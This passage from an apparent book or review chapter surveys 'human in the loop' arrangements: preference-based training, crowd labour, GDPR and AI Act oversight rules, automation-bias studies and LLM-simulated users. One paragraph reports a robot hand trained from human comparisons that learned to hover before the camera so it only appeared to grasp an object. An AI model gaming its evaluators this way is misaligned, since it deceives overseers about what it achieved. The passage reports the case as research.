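Wang, Guo and Chen (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning*, note that workers differ in skill, so later methods give some votes more weight. With two possible answers and independent mistakes, the best weight for a worker who is right with probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This is 2.20 for a worker who is right 90 percent of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60 percent of the time, so one worker of the first kind should narrowly outvote five of the second. Neither equal nor weighted voting helps when a misleading picture fools everybody in the same way.

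### Training from comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two things is better than to give each a consistent score. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used this to train programs for tasks that are hard to define, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. A person watched two clips of the robot, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learned to predict these choices:

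*P*(A preferred to B) = *e*^(*R*_A) / (*e*^(*R*_A) + *e*^(*R*_B))

*R*_A and *R*_B are the total rewards that the model assigns to clips A and B. If they are 3 and 2, the model predicts that the person will choose A 73 percent of the time. If the person chooses B, training moves the two totals closer together. Meanwhile, the robot uses the model's rewards to practise by reinforcement learning and produces new clips for the person to compare.

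The backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. On a set of standard simulated-robot tasks, 700 comparisons gave results close to training with the true reward. Atari games took 5,500, with more mixed results. The person judged less than 1 percent of what the program did, and the reward model scored the rest. Christiano and his colleagues also allowed for human error by assuming a 10 percent chance that any answer was random.

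Random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but errors that always go the same way do not. In one of OpenAI's tests, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people comparing clips had time and were paying attention, but they couldn't tell from a single camera angle whether the hand had grasped the object.

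OpenAI later used the same approach to make language models follow instructions. In its 2022 InstructGPT project, about 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the models' outputs. People preferred the resulting model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The contractors strongly influenced what counted as a good answer for everyone who used the model.

### Ghost work

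In their 2019 book *Ghost Work*, the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri describe the people who do the tasks that software can't in apparently automatic services. In one example, a ride-hailing driver shaves off his beard, and software can no longer match a new picture of him to the photograph on file. A worker in India compares the two pictures and decides whether the driver can keep driving. Neither the driver nor the passenger knows that the worker exists. Gray and Suri expect such jobs to keep appearing, because each advance in automation creates new tasks that machines can't yet finish.

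The worker is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because the driver can't work until somebody answers, but the worker has little power over anything else. Clients on Mechanical Turk could refuse to pay for work and still keep it. In 2018 Kotaro Hara and colleagues analysed 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers there and estimated median earnings at about $2 an hour, counting unpaid time spent searching for tasks and doing work that clients rejected. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers had earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, which OpenAI used to build a safety filter.

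In the late 2000s, Lilly Irani and Six Silberman launched Turkopticon, a browser add-on that lets Mechanical Turk workers rate clients on pay, fairness, communication and speed of payment. The ratings appear next to a client's tasks, so workers can avoid clients who reject good work. The marketplace already gave clients a similar way to screen workers by their record. Turkopticon couldn't set a minimum wage or overturn a rejection.

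### Who labels data now

Crowd workers have started to use language models to do their tasks. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that 33 to 46 percent of them had used a language model. A company that buys human judgements may therefore be getting a language model's judgements instead, without knowing which model produced them.

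AI companies have moved towards hiring specialists. As models improved, people without training in law or chemistry could no longer tell a good answer in those fields from one that was merely plausible. Firms such as Mercor recruit doctors, lawyers and scientists to write test questions and grade answers, and pay them far more than Mechanical Turk workers earn. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed about 500 general annotators and said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. General labelling continues, and in Kenya the workers who do it have formed a Data Labelers Association to press for better conditions.

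Machines have also taken over many of the comparisons. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, people wrote a list of principles and a language model used it to judge which of two answers was less harmful. People still compared answers for helpfulness. In 2023 Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google trained one summarising model on human preferences and another on a language model's. Human judges preferred the first model's summaries to an ordinary model's 73 percent of the time, and the second's 71 percent of the time. This is good evidence that machine comparisons work for summaries, which are short and easy to judge, but people still had to make the final comparison.

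In mathematics and programming, training often needs neither kind of judge. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, released in January 2025, with rules that checked whether a final answer was correct or a program passed its tests. For the fuller R1 model, it still used learned preferences to reward helpful and harmless answers to general questions.

Combining human and machine judgements may work better than replacing human judges completely. In 2025 Lester James Miranda and colleagues published a method that predicts which comparisons would benefit from a human judge and sends the rest to a language model. Reward models trained on the mixture did better than those trained only on human or only on machine judgements. Human judges helped most with requests of moderate difficulty or moderate safety concern.

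## The 2010s to 2026: the person who reviews a machine's decision

Annotators help build a model by ranking its answers. When a bank or government office uses a model to make decisions about people, someone else may have to check those decisions. In the 2010s, lawmakers began to treat this reviewer as a safeguard for the people affected, such as applicants for loans, jobs or benefits, who usually never meet the reviewer.

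### "Solely" automated decisions

Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic refusal of credit is the usual example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person put their case, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

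Human intervention after an automated decision gives the applicant a remedy, but human involvement beforehand may mean that the decision is no longer "solely" automated, in which case the applicant loses the protection of Article 22. For example, if a lender's software refuses 1,000 applications a month and a clerk spends ten seconds confirming each refusal, the lender can argue that a human made every decision, even though the clerk spent less than three hours on all of them.

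Regulators tried to close this gap. European data protection authorities advised that a token gesture doesn't count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The ICO, the British regulator, notes in *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?* that a process can still be solely automated if a human only enters the data. The United Kingdom has since rewritten its version of the article, which now treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" (Mishcon de Reya, *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*).

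The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, considered a related problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the banks made the decisions, but the court held that the score itself is the automated decision when lenders draw "strongly" on it. The court's press release on the judgment, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), states that companies may carry out such scoring only under certain conditions. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the judges relied on the German court's finding that lenders did draw strongly on the score, so that a poor one almost always led to a refusal.

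The judgment focuses on what the person at the bank does, which is better than asking only whether a person is involved. But a high rate of agreement with the score doesn't show how carefully that person reviews it. A loan officer who follows the score 97 percent of the time may be clicking without reading, or may have checked every case and found the score right that often.

Article 22 may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the package would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a draft from the member states' governments that appeared to drop this change, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize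 negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the governments agreed their position in October 2026, while the European Parliament had not yet settled its own. The original wording remains in force.

### Article 14 and its date

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further and describes what an overseer should be able to do. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit and public benefits. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. The abilities listed in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the current text, correspond fairly well to three of the four questions that help to judge any role in a loop:

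| What the overseer should be able to do | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and spot anomalies | Knowledge |
| Interpret its output correctly | Knowledge |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Attention |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output, or not use it at all | Power to change the outcome |
| Interrupt it with a stop button or something similar | Power to change the outcome |

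The list doesn't mention time, so an overseer could have all five abilities and still have a quota of 300 cases a day. Another article of the Act requires the organisation using the system to give its overseers training, authority and support, and "support" could be read to include enough time.

The row on attention is unusual because it brings automation bias, a finding from flight simulators, into a statute. However, people who know about a bias can still be affected by it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for concentrating on the makers of a system and neglecting design and working conditions as causes of the bias. Compliance is also hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives effective oversight as an example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests can't easily cover. An inspector can find a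 stop button in minutes, but to learn whether overseers catch mistakes, somebody has to plant mistakes and count how many the overseers miss.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for software that uses faces or other features to identify people at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer independently accepts 10 percent of false matches, only 1 percent will get past both. More will get through if the same resemblances mislead both reviewers. Police, border and asylum authorities, the most obvious users of such software, are exempt where the law considers the rule disproportionate.

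None of these duties applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR, postponed them. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already in use by those dates will be exempt unless their makers change the design significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

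### Green's case against human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, argued in 2022 that such rules can do more harm than good. He examined 41 policies from around the world that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. Some restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Others stress that officials keep their discretion. In 2016, for instance, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a defendant's risk score at sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. A third group requires human involvement to be "meaningful", which usually means that the person reviewing the output must have authority, training or an explanation of it.

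His argument runs as follows:

1. All of these policies assume that people can notice when an algorithm is wrong and correct it. Green calls this "an uninterrogated assumption", in a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote.
2. The evidence is against it. Restricting solely automated decisions does little if a superficial check is enough to escape the restriction. Officials who have discretion often use it badly. In Kentucky, judges overrode a recommendation to release moderate-risk defendants without cash bail more often when the defendant was Black. Explanations and training haven't reliably solved the problem.
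3. An algorithm with a human overseer nevertheless looks safer, so an agency can adopt one that it could not otherwise have defended.
4. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can point to the official who was supposed to catch the mistake.

The policy therefore reassures people without protecting them. Green proposed shifting the burden to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it before the agency adopted it.

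The argument depends mostly on its second step. Much of the evidence for that step comes from volunteers doing unfamiliar tasks online. In experiments by Green and Yiling Chen, for example, people couldn't judge their own accuracy or that of a risk score. Experienced officials with their own sources of information may do better. Green's proposal holds even if some of them do, because it requires an agency to show that its overseers are effective and doesn't assume that all overseers fail.

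The third step is about incentives. Wilson and colleagues add the example of a draft European law on AI liability, which the Commission withdrew in 2025. The draft excluded systems in which a human played a role, so companies had a reason to say a system had a human in the loop without explaining what the human did.

### The moral crumple zone

The last step of Green's argument draws on the "moral crumple zone", which the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, even if they had little control over what it did, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

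On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down towards a phone streaming a television programme. US investigators found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and sounded a warning only 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for Vasquez to brake. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and had reduced the crew from two people to one. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

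The investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision, so Vasquez was partly to blame. But they also faulted Uber for doing too little about its drivers' complacency, a problem psychologists had documented for decades. Uber had relied on one person, doing a job that people do badly, as the last protection against its software's mistakes.

### Explanations, and thinking first

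One common proposal is to have the machine explain its decisions so that the reviewer can spot bad reasoning. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in 2021 with more than 1,500 people. Some judged whether reviews of books or beers were positive, and others answered logic questions from a law school admission test. An AI suggested answers and was right about 84 percent of the time on the reviews and 65 percent on the logic questions, roughly as often as people were. In many earlier studies, by contrast, the AI was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made them follow it more often would have seemed to help.

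People got better results when they saw the AI's suggestions along with its confidence. Adding explanations didn't improve results further, but it persuaded people to accept the AI's answer more often, whether the answer was right or wrong. A fluent explanation for a wrong answer can sound as good as one for a right answer, especially to someone who has no other way to check.

In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos varied when 199 people saw an AI's advice. The participants chose how to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates while keeping its flavour. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click to see it. These obstacles reduced overreliance, the acceptance of wrong suggestions, but did not eliminate it.

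The designs that reduced overreliance helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so an employer who chooses software by asking staff which version they like may choose the one that leads to the most mistakes. In an office with a long queue, a manager would ask to remove a 30-second wait before any other feature.

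### When two are worse than one

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They compared people working with AI against whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Their measure, Hedges' *g*, expresses the difference in standard deviations, so a negative number means that the combination did worse than the better of the two:

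| Results included | *g* |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Deciding between options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or picture | +0.19 |
| The person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The AI was better alone | −0.54 |

The figure for creation tasks is uncertain because it rests on only 34 of the 370 results and, on its own, can't be distinguished from no effect. There is stronger evidence that the effect of combining people and AI depends on which does better alone. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. People who know birds can tell which of the AI's suggestions to ignore. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. People who can barely spot a fake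 review can't tell when the AI has judged one wrongly.

Simple arithmetic shows why review gets harder as the machine improves. Suppose the machine is right with probability *a* on yes-or-no decisions. The reviewer overturns a share *f* of its right answers and a share *c* of its wrong ones. Together they are right with this probability:

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

This is higher than *a* only if the reviewer fixes more mistakes than they introduce:

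*c* / *f* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

If a machine is right 73 percent of the time, its reviewer must be 2.7 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one to fix as many errors as they introduce. At 95 percent, the ratio is 19, so a reviewer who wrongly overturns 2 percent of the good decisions must catch 38 percent of the bad ones. Bad decisions are also rarer at that accuracy, and people watch least well when errors are rare. If the mistakes the reviewer fixes do ten times as much harm as those the reviewer introduces, the ratio needed at 95 percent falls to 1.9.

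Wilson and colleagues conclude from the meta-analysis that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. The meta-analysis doesn't establish this, because it measures the gap between the combined score and the better of the human's and the AI's separate scores, not the combined score itself. If the AI's score on hotel reviews rose from 73 to 90 percent and the combined score rose from 69 to 80, the gap would grow from 4 points to 10 even though the decisions had improved. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's 2022 experiment supports the claim more directly. He had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job applications with an AI's help, and those with the better AI put in less effort and were less accurate than those with a worse one.

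The right comparison also depends on what would happen without the reviewer. The last row of the table is relevant to an agency considering whether to let the AI decide alone. An agency considering whether to give its staff an AI should compare staff who use it with staff who don't, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI helped people on average.

### Doctors as reviewers

In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues tested 50 doctors on difficult written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4, then a leading language model, scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and doctors with only their usual resources scored 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who could use GPT-4 gained almost nothing from it, even though it was better than they were at this task. Written cases leave out most of a doctor's advantage, since the doctor can't examine the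 patient or notice that they look frightened.

A 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan is relevant to the hope behind the AI Act that awareness will protect overseers. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received correct advice from a language model on six cases, and half received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. All were free to ignore the advice. The average score was about 85 percent with correct advice and 73 percent with the errors, so the training hadn't stopped the model from misleading the doctors.

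Another 2025 study, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, suggests that reviewers may get worse over time. They examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had started using AI to point out polyps. In procedures done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent before the AI was introduced to 22.4 percent afterwards. Bainbridge would have predicted such a decline in people who stop practising, but the study compared two periods without assigning doctors at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall.

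### Where review works

Review has worked in at least one government office of the kind Green worries about. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse see a computer-generated risk score and decide whether to send an investigator. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and nobody told the staff. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used the fault as a natural experiment and found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

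Unlike most laboratory volunteers, the county's staff could form a view of the case before seeing the score, because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records. A later study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that decisions based on the score alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the rates at which Black and white children were investigated, and that the staff's decisions reduced it to 9 points. The county never meant staff to rely on the score alone, and a smaller gap doesn't prove that each decision was right. Still, the staff's overrides went in the opposite direction from the Kentucky judges' overrides.

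Breast cancer screening provides the largest test. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In a trial led by Kristina Lång with about 106,000 women, software gave each mammogram in one group a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest score, and one read the rest. In results published in 2025, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, with nearly the same rate of false alarms and 44 percent fewer readings. Finding more cancers is an advantage only if the extra ones would have caused harm. Results from early 2026 partly addressed this concern. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often ones a radiologist missed, were no more common with the software (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it).

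The software in this trial mainly directed the radiologists' attention, and they judged the picture themselves. German screening centres tried another order, which Nora Eisemann and colleagues described in 2025. If a radiologist had called a mammogram normal but the software found it highly suspicious, an alert prompted a second look. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses in a study of about 463,000 women. The radiologist had reached an independent judgement before the software reviewed it, much as people chose first in one version of Buçinca's experiment. Radiologists decided when to use the software, so the study is weaker evidence of the software's overall effect than the Swedish trial.

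Sterz and colleagues trace the success or failure of oversight to the design of the system, the individual overseer and the surroundings. These cases meet at least two of their conditions for successful oversight, power and knowledge. The Allegheny staff could override the score, and the radiologists had the same images as the software. Both groups were also doing their own jobs with help from a machine. A clerk whose whole job is to confirm refusals has no separate source of information and little reason to look for one.

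### Who is in whose loop

Several researchers think the phrase "human in the loop" encourages bad design because it puts the machine at the centre and fits the person in afterwards. In his 2022 book *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman offered the slogan "humans in the group; computers in the loop", meaning that people work with colleagues, managers and regulators and use computers as powerful tools. He therefore proposed safeguards that don't rely on one person noticing a mistake in time, including audit trails that record what a system did, a safety culture inside companies, and independent bodies that investigate failures. He also objected to calling AI a teammate. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* accepts his worry that doing so could weaken human control, but allows for collaboration if people keep the final authority.

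*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) uses the reversal to distinguish two kinds of system. A video recommendation service has a human in the loop when somebody corrects its choices, because the AI still decides what to show. When a doctor prescribes steroids for a painful knee, an AI may warn that the patient has diabetes, and the doctor can change the prescription or explain that the pain matters more. This is AI in the loop, because the doctor is in charge and would treat the patient even without the AI.

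The distinction affects how to test a system. For the video service, it may be enough to measure how often the AI is right. For the doctor's assistant, Natarajan and colleagues want to know whether patients get healthier, which also depends on how the doctor interprets the warning. The Swedish trial tested this by counting cancers. The boundary is not always clear. Natarajan and colleagues class fraud detection as automation with a human in the loop, in which the AI flags suspicious payments and people confirm the suspicions. But if a payment goes through unless a person confirms the suspicion, the person seems to be making the decision.

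*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* avoids the question of who is at the centre by counting the points at which a person's answer can change the result. Its example is a route planner:

- In *trivial monitoring*, the software presents one route and the driver can only take it or ignore it.
- In *endpoint action*, the software offers several routes, such as the fastest and the most economical, and the driver picks one.
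- In *involved interaction*, the driver says "I want to visit my sibling" and the software asks questions along the way. It may end up suggesting the train or another day.

The categories come from computability theory, where a program may consult an "oracle" that supplies answers it can't compute. In trivial monitoring, the program would give the same answer whoever the oracle was. Involved interaction gives people the most influence and lets them see intermediate steps, but it makes responsibility harder to assign. A driver who has answered twenty questions from the software understands the route better, though it is less clear whether the driver or the software is to blame if the route is bad. If a law requires both an understandable decision and a single responsible person, the two requirements may conflict.

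Wilson and colleagues argue that putting the computer in the loop repeats the original mistake. It still implies that a decision system contains a loop, which they deny, and it reduces the many ways of combining people and machines to a position on a single scale. They call the result "humanwashing", by analogy with the "greenwashing" of companies that exaggerate their environmental record. The charge fits a lender whose clerk confirms every refusal, but not Allegheny County so well, where staff changed outcomes regardless of what the arrangement is called.

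Wherever the phrase "human in the loop" appears, they suggest asking whether the person is helping to train a system or to make a decision, what effect the person has, and what evidence there is of that effect. The Swedish radiologists' effect can be stated in cancers found per thousand women. To judge the clerk's effect, the lender would need to know how many refusals the clerk reversed and how many of those reversals were right. A log of clicks records only the number of reversals.

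## 2023 to 2026: social agents built on language models

Reviewers make decisions about a machine's output, but most people use language models by talking to them. Rea, the animated estate agent of 2000, could continue after any reply, whatever it said, whereas a chatbot built on a language model responds to the reply's content. Researchers could therefore study a person and an agent as partners without writing a script or having a hidden operator control the agent. They soon found that they could also run studies without a human participant.

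### Characters with goals and secrets

In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford University and Google presented Generative Agents, a simulated town of 25 characters whose words and actions came from a language model. The program kept a written record of what each character saw and did. Before a character acted, the program looked up the entries that were most recent, important and relevant. Now and then it also had the model draw general conclusions from the entries. The resulting record resembles the life story that Dautenhahn wanted agents to have. After the researchers gave one character the idea of a Valentine's Day party, other characters passed on the invitation, and five came.

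Park's group interviewed the characters and asked 100 people to rank the answers by how believable they were. The full system ranked above versions that lacked parts of its memory and above crowd workers who answered in character. But a believable character may still be bad at getting what it wants from others, and the researchers noticed that their characters rarely refused a suggestion.

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gave two characters private goals that could conflict. Either character can be a model or a person. In one task, a buyer wants to pay $80 for an antique chair and the seller wants $90, and neither knows the other's figure. They alternate for up to 20 turns, and on each turn a character can speak, gesture, act or leave. A judge then scores each character on seven criteria: reaching the goal, behaving believably, learning something, keeping secrets, preserving the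 relationship, following social rules and gaining money.

GPT-4 did most of the judging. When models played the characters, its scores correlated with people's at 0.71 for reaching the goal but only 0.22 for keeping secrets. On 20 tasks that Zhou and colleagues picked because they were hard for GPT-4, the model scored 4.85 out of 10 for reaching its goal with a human partner. People scored 5.95 with GPT-4 and 6.15 with each other. The gap was probably smaller on ordinary tasks. When GPT-4's target price for a purchase was $454, it sometimes opened by offering $454, so bargaining could only raise the price. A person with the same task opened at $400.

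Each of these conversations is a single meeting, so it can't test whether an agent maintains a relationship, which Dautenhahn's definition requires. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) linked conversations into long series. Models with a simple memory got worse at reaching their goals as a series went on, while people did consistently well.

### Social tests in 2026

Models now beat people on some written tests of social judgement. In *NICE*, Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked five models and 14 Chinese adults to rank three responses to a situation from best to worst. The models matched the ranking given by experts 75.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.4 percent for the adults. However, the models were consistently weak on communication, including long conversations and non-verbal signals. Ranking responses is also easier than producing a good one.

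In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people compare replies that 15 models wrote for characters in invented situations, such as a strained coffee between two former colleagues. Judges found the models much better at understanding a situation than at acting in it. A model might recognise that a friend was embarrassed, then say nothing that helped. Some of this difference may arise because people complain more about clumsy replies, which are more annoying than clumsy inferences. The study ranked models only against each other, so it doesn't show how they compare with people. Companies have since released newer models than those in either study.

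A good score from a judge may not mean a good result. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) checks outcomes as well as judged quality. The training method with the highest verified success rate reached only 31.67 percent, and it did not have the highest judged score for reaching goals.

### When a model plays the person

Developers now often reverse the Wizard of Oz method by having a language model stand in for the user. Unlike the simulated users in Maes and Kozierok's test, a language model can hold a whole conversation.

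A language model can also replace the person in training. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) used GPT-4's ratings to improve social agents. In *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026), GPT-4o was the conversation partner in all the main experiments. If one model is the partner and another is the judge, an agent can practise social skills with no human in the loop.

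What the agent learns then depends on what the judge rewards. *SocialRL* (2026) trained small models by reinforcement learning and tested them on hard SOTOPIA tasks with GPT-5.5 as the partner. One scored 5.94 for reaching its goal, while a model trained by imitation scored 5.11. But on the relationship score, which runs from −5 to 5, it got only 0.26, while the model trained by imitation got 2.30.

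### How simulated customers differ from real ones

The largest comparison of real and simulated users is by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline. Normally a language model plays the customer, and a program checks whether the agent has left the company's database in the right state. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customer in the same 165 tasks, then compared them with 31 simulators. GPT-4o differed from the people in these ways:

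| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A person might begin by saying only that they need help with a return, while a user simulator often gives the name, e-mail address, order number and date at once, so the agent never has to ask. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and reached 77.8 percent with some.

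Simulators also rated the agent more leniently than people did. GPT-5.1, for example, rated it as much more humanlike than the people who had talked to it did. People also disagreed with the results of the program that checked the database. They considered 70.6 percent of its "failures" successful, and a third of its "successes" failed or only partly successful. Neither people nor the program is always right. A customer, for example, may leave happy without knowing that the agent has booked the wrong flight.

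More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically. An early attempt to prompt a simulator with the study's findings moved some of its habits closer to people's but lowered its overall realism score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Special training may work better. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), a small, specially trained model averaged 0.726 on ten tests of simulating people, compared with 0.663 for GPT-5.4. But the four specially trained simulators that Zhou and colleagues tried were less realistic than the best general ones, so a model that scores well on such tests may not simulate customers realistically.

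In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) examined whether the errors affect everyone equally. The same agent's success rate ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 percent depending on which model played the customer. They then chose 18 shopping tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, and gave them to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

The agent's success rate on these tasks averaged 50 percent with simulated customers, by design, and 45.2 percent with Americans. The averages were close only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8 percent of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and 39.0 percent of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60 percent of the time with the simulator. Some of the difference on the hardest tasks may be chance, because Seshadri and colleagues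 judged difficulty from five runs. An agent with a 20 percent chance of succeeding at a task will fail all five runs about a third of the time.

The agent's success rate also differed between groups of Americans. It was 50.6 percent for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1 and 33.4 percent. The simulator also predicted results less accurately for the speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company that tested its agent only on simulated customers could therefore overlook the customers it served worst.

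These studies change conclusions about how often an agent succeeds, how much people like it and which users it fails. They don't show whether tests with simulated users would rank competing agents in the wrong order, because each study used the same agent throughout its main comparison. The human participants were also paid to play customers, and someone who has really lost a $400 fare may be less patient.

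### Why simulate people at all

Human judges are expensive. Wang and colleagues spent $132,400 recruiting and training annotators and collected 17,676 votes, or about $7.50 a vote. A developer who changes an agent every day can't pay hundreds of people to test each version. Simulated users reduce this expense and can repeat the same task thousands of times, which makes it easier to tell whether a change in the agent changed the result.

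Simulation also avoids exposing people to harm. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) simulates students who consult a chatbot, so researchers can vary its style without giving real children bad advice. But the simulated students also come from a model, and if it misrepresents how children respond to flattery, the simulation will give wrong results about the effects of flattery on a class.

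Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. Results from the smaller set can also be used to correct those from the larger one. Suppose an agent succeeds in 75 percent of all tasks with simulated users. On the tasks that people repeat, it succeeds in 74 percent with simulators and 62 percent with people. Subtracting the 12-point gap gives an estimate of 63 percent for all tasks with people. This approach is a sensible compromise if the repeated tasks are typical and the people resemble the agent's eventual users.

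### A month with a chatbot

Finding out what months of conversation do to a person requires human participants rather than simulated users. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a trial published by OpenAI and the MIT Media Laboratory, Fang, Liu, Pattie Maes and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

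People who used the chatbot more ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But they chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavier use instead of the other way round. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether having one is better or worse than having none.

The effects of voice and topic are also uncertain. The March 2025 report found that people who used a voice chatbot were slightly less lonely than people who used text, after adjusting for time spent. That adjustment is risky because the voice affected how long people talked. They talked for about six minutes a day with the engaging voice and four with text. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* reports that the trial found no significant effect of the assigned conditions, which is the safer conclusion.

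Experiments that take chatbots away from users give better evidence of the chatbots' effects. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness and increased both the number of people participants met in person and the time they spent with them. Most participants had used AI mainly for practical work, and without it some asked other people for help instead.

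The statistical evidence for the reduction in loneliness is not very strong (*p* = 0.03; chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3 percent of the time). Participants also knew they had given something up, which may have prompted them to fill the time with friends. Still, the reduction was there two weeks after they went back to their assistants, perhaps because a few requests for help had revived friendships that then continued without further effort.

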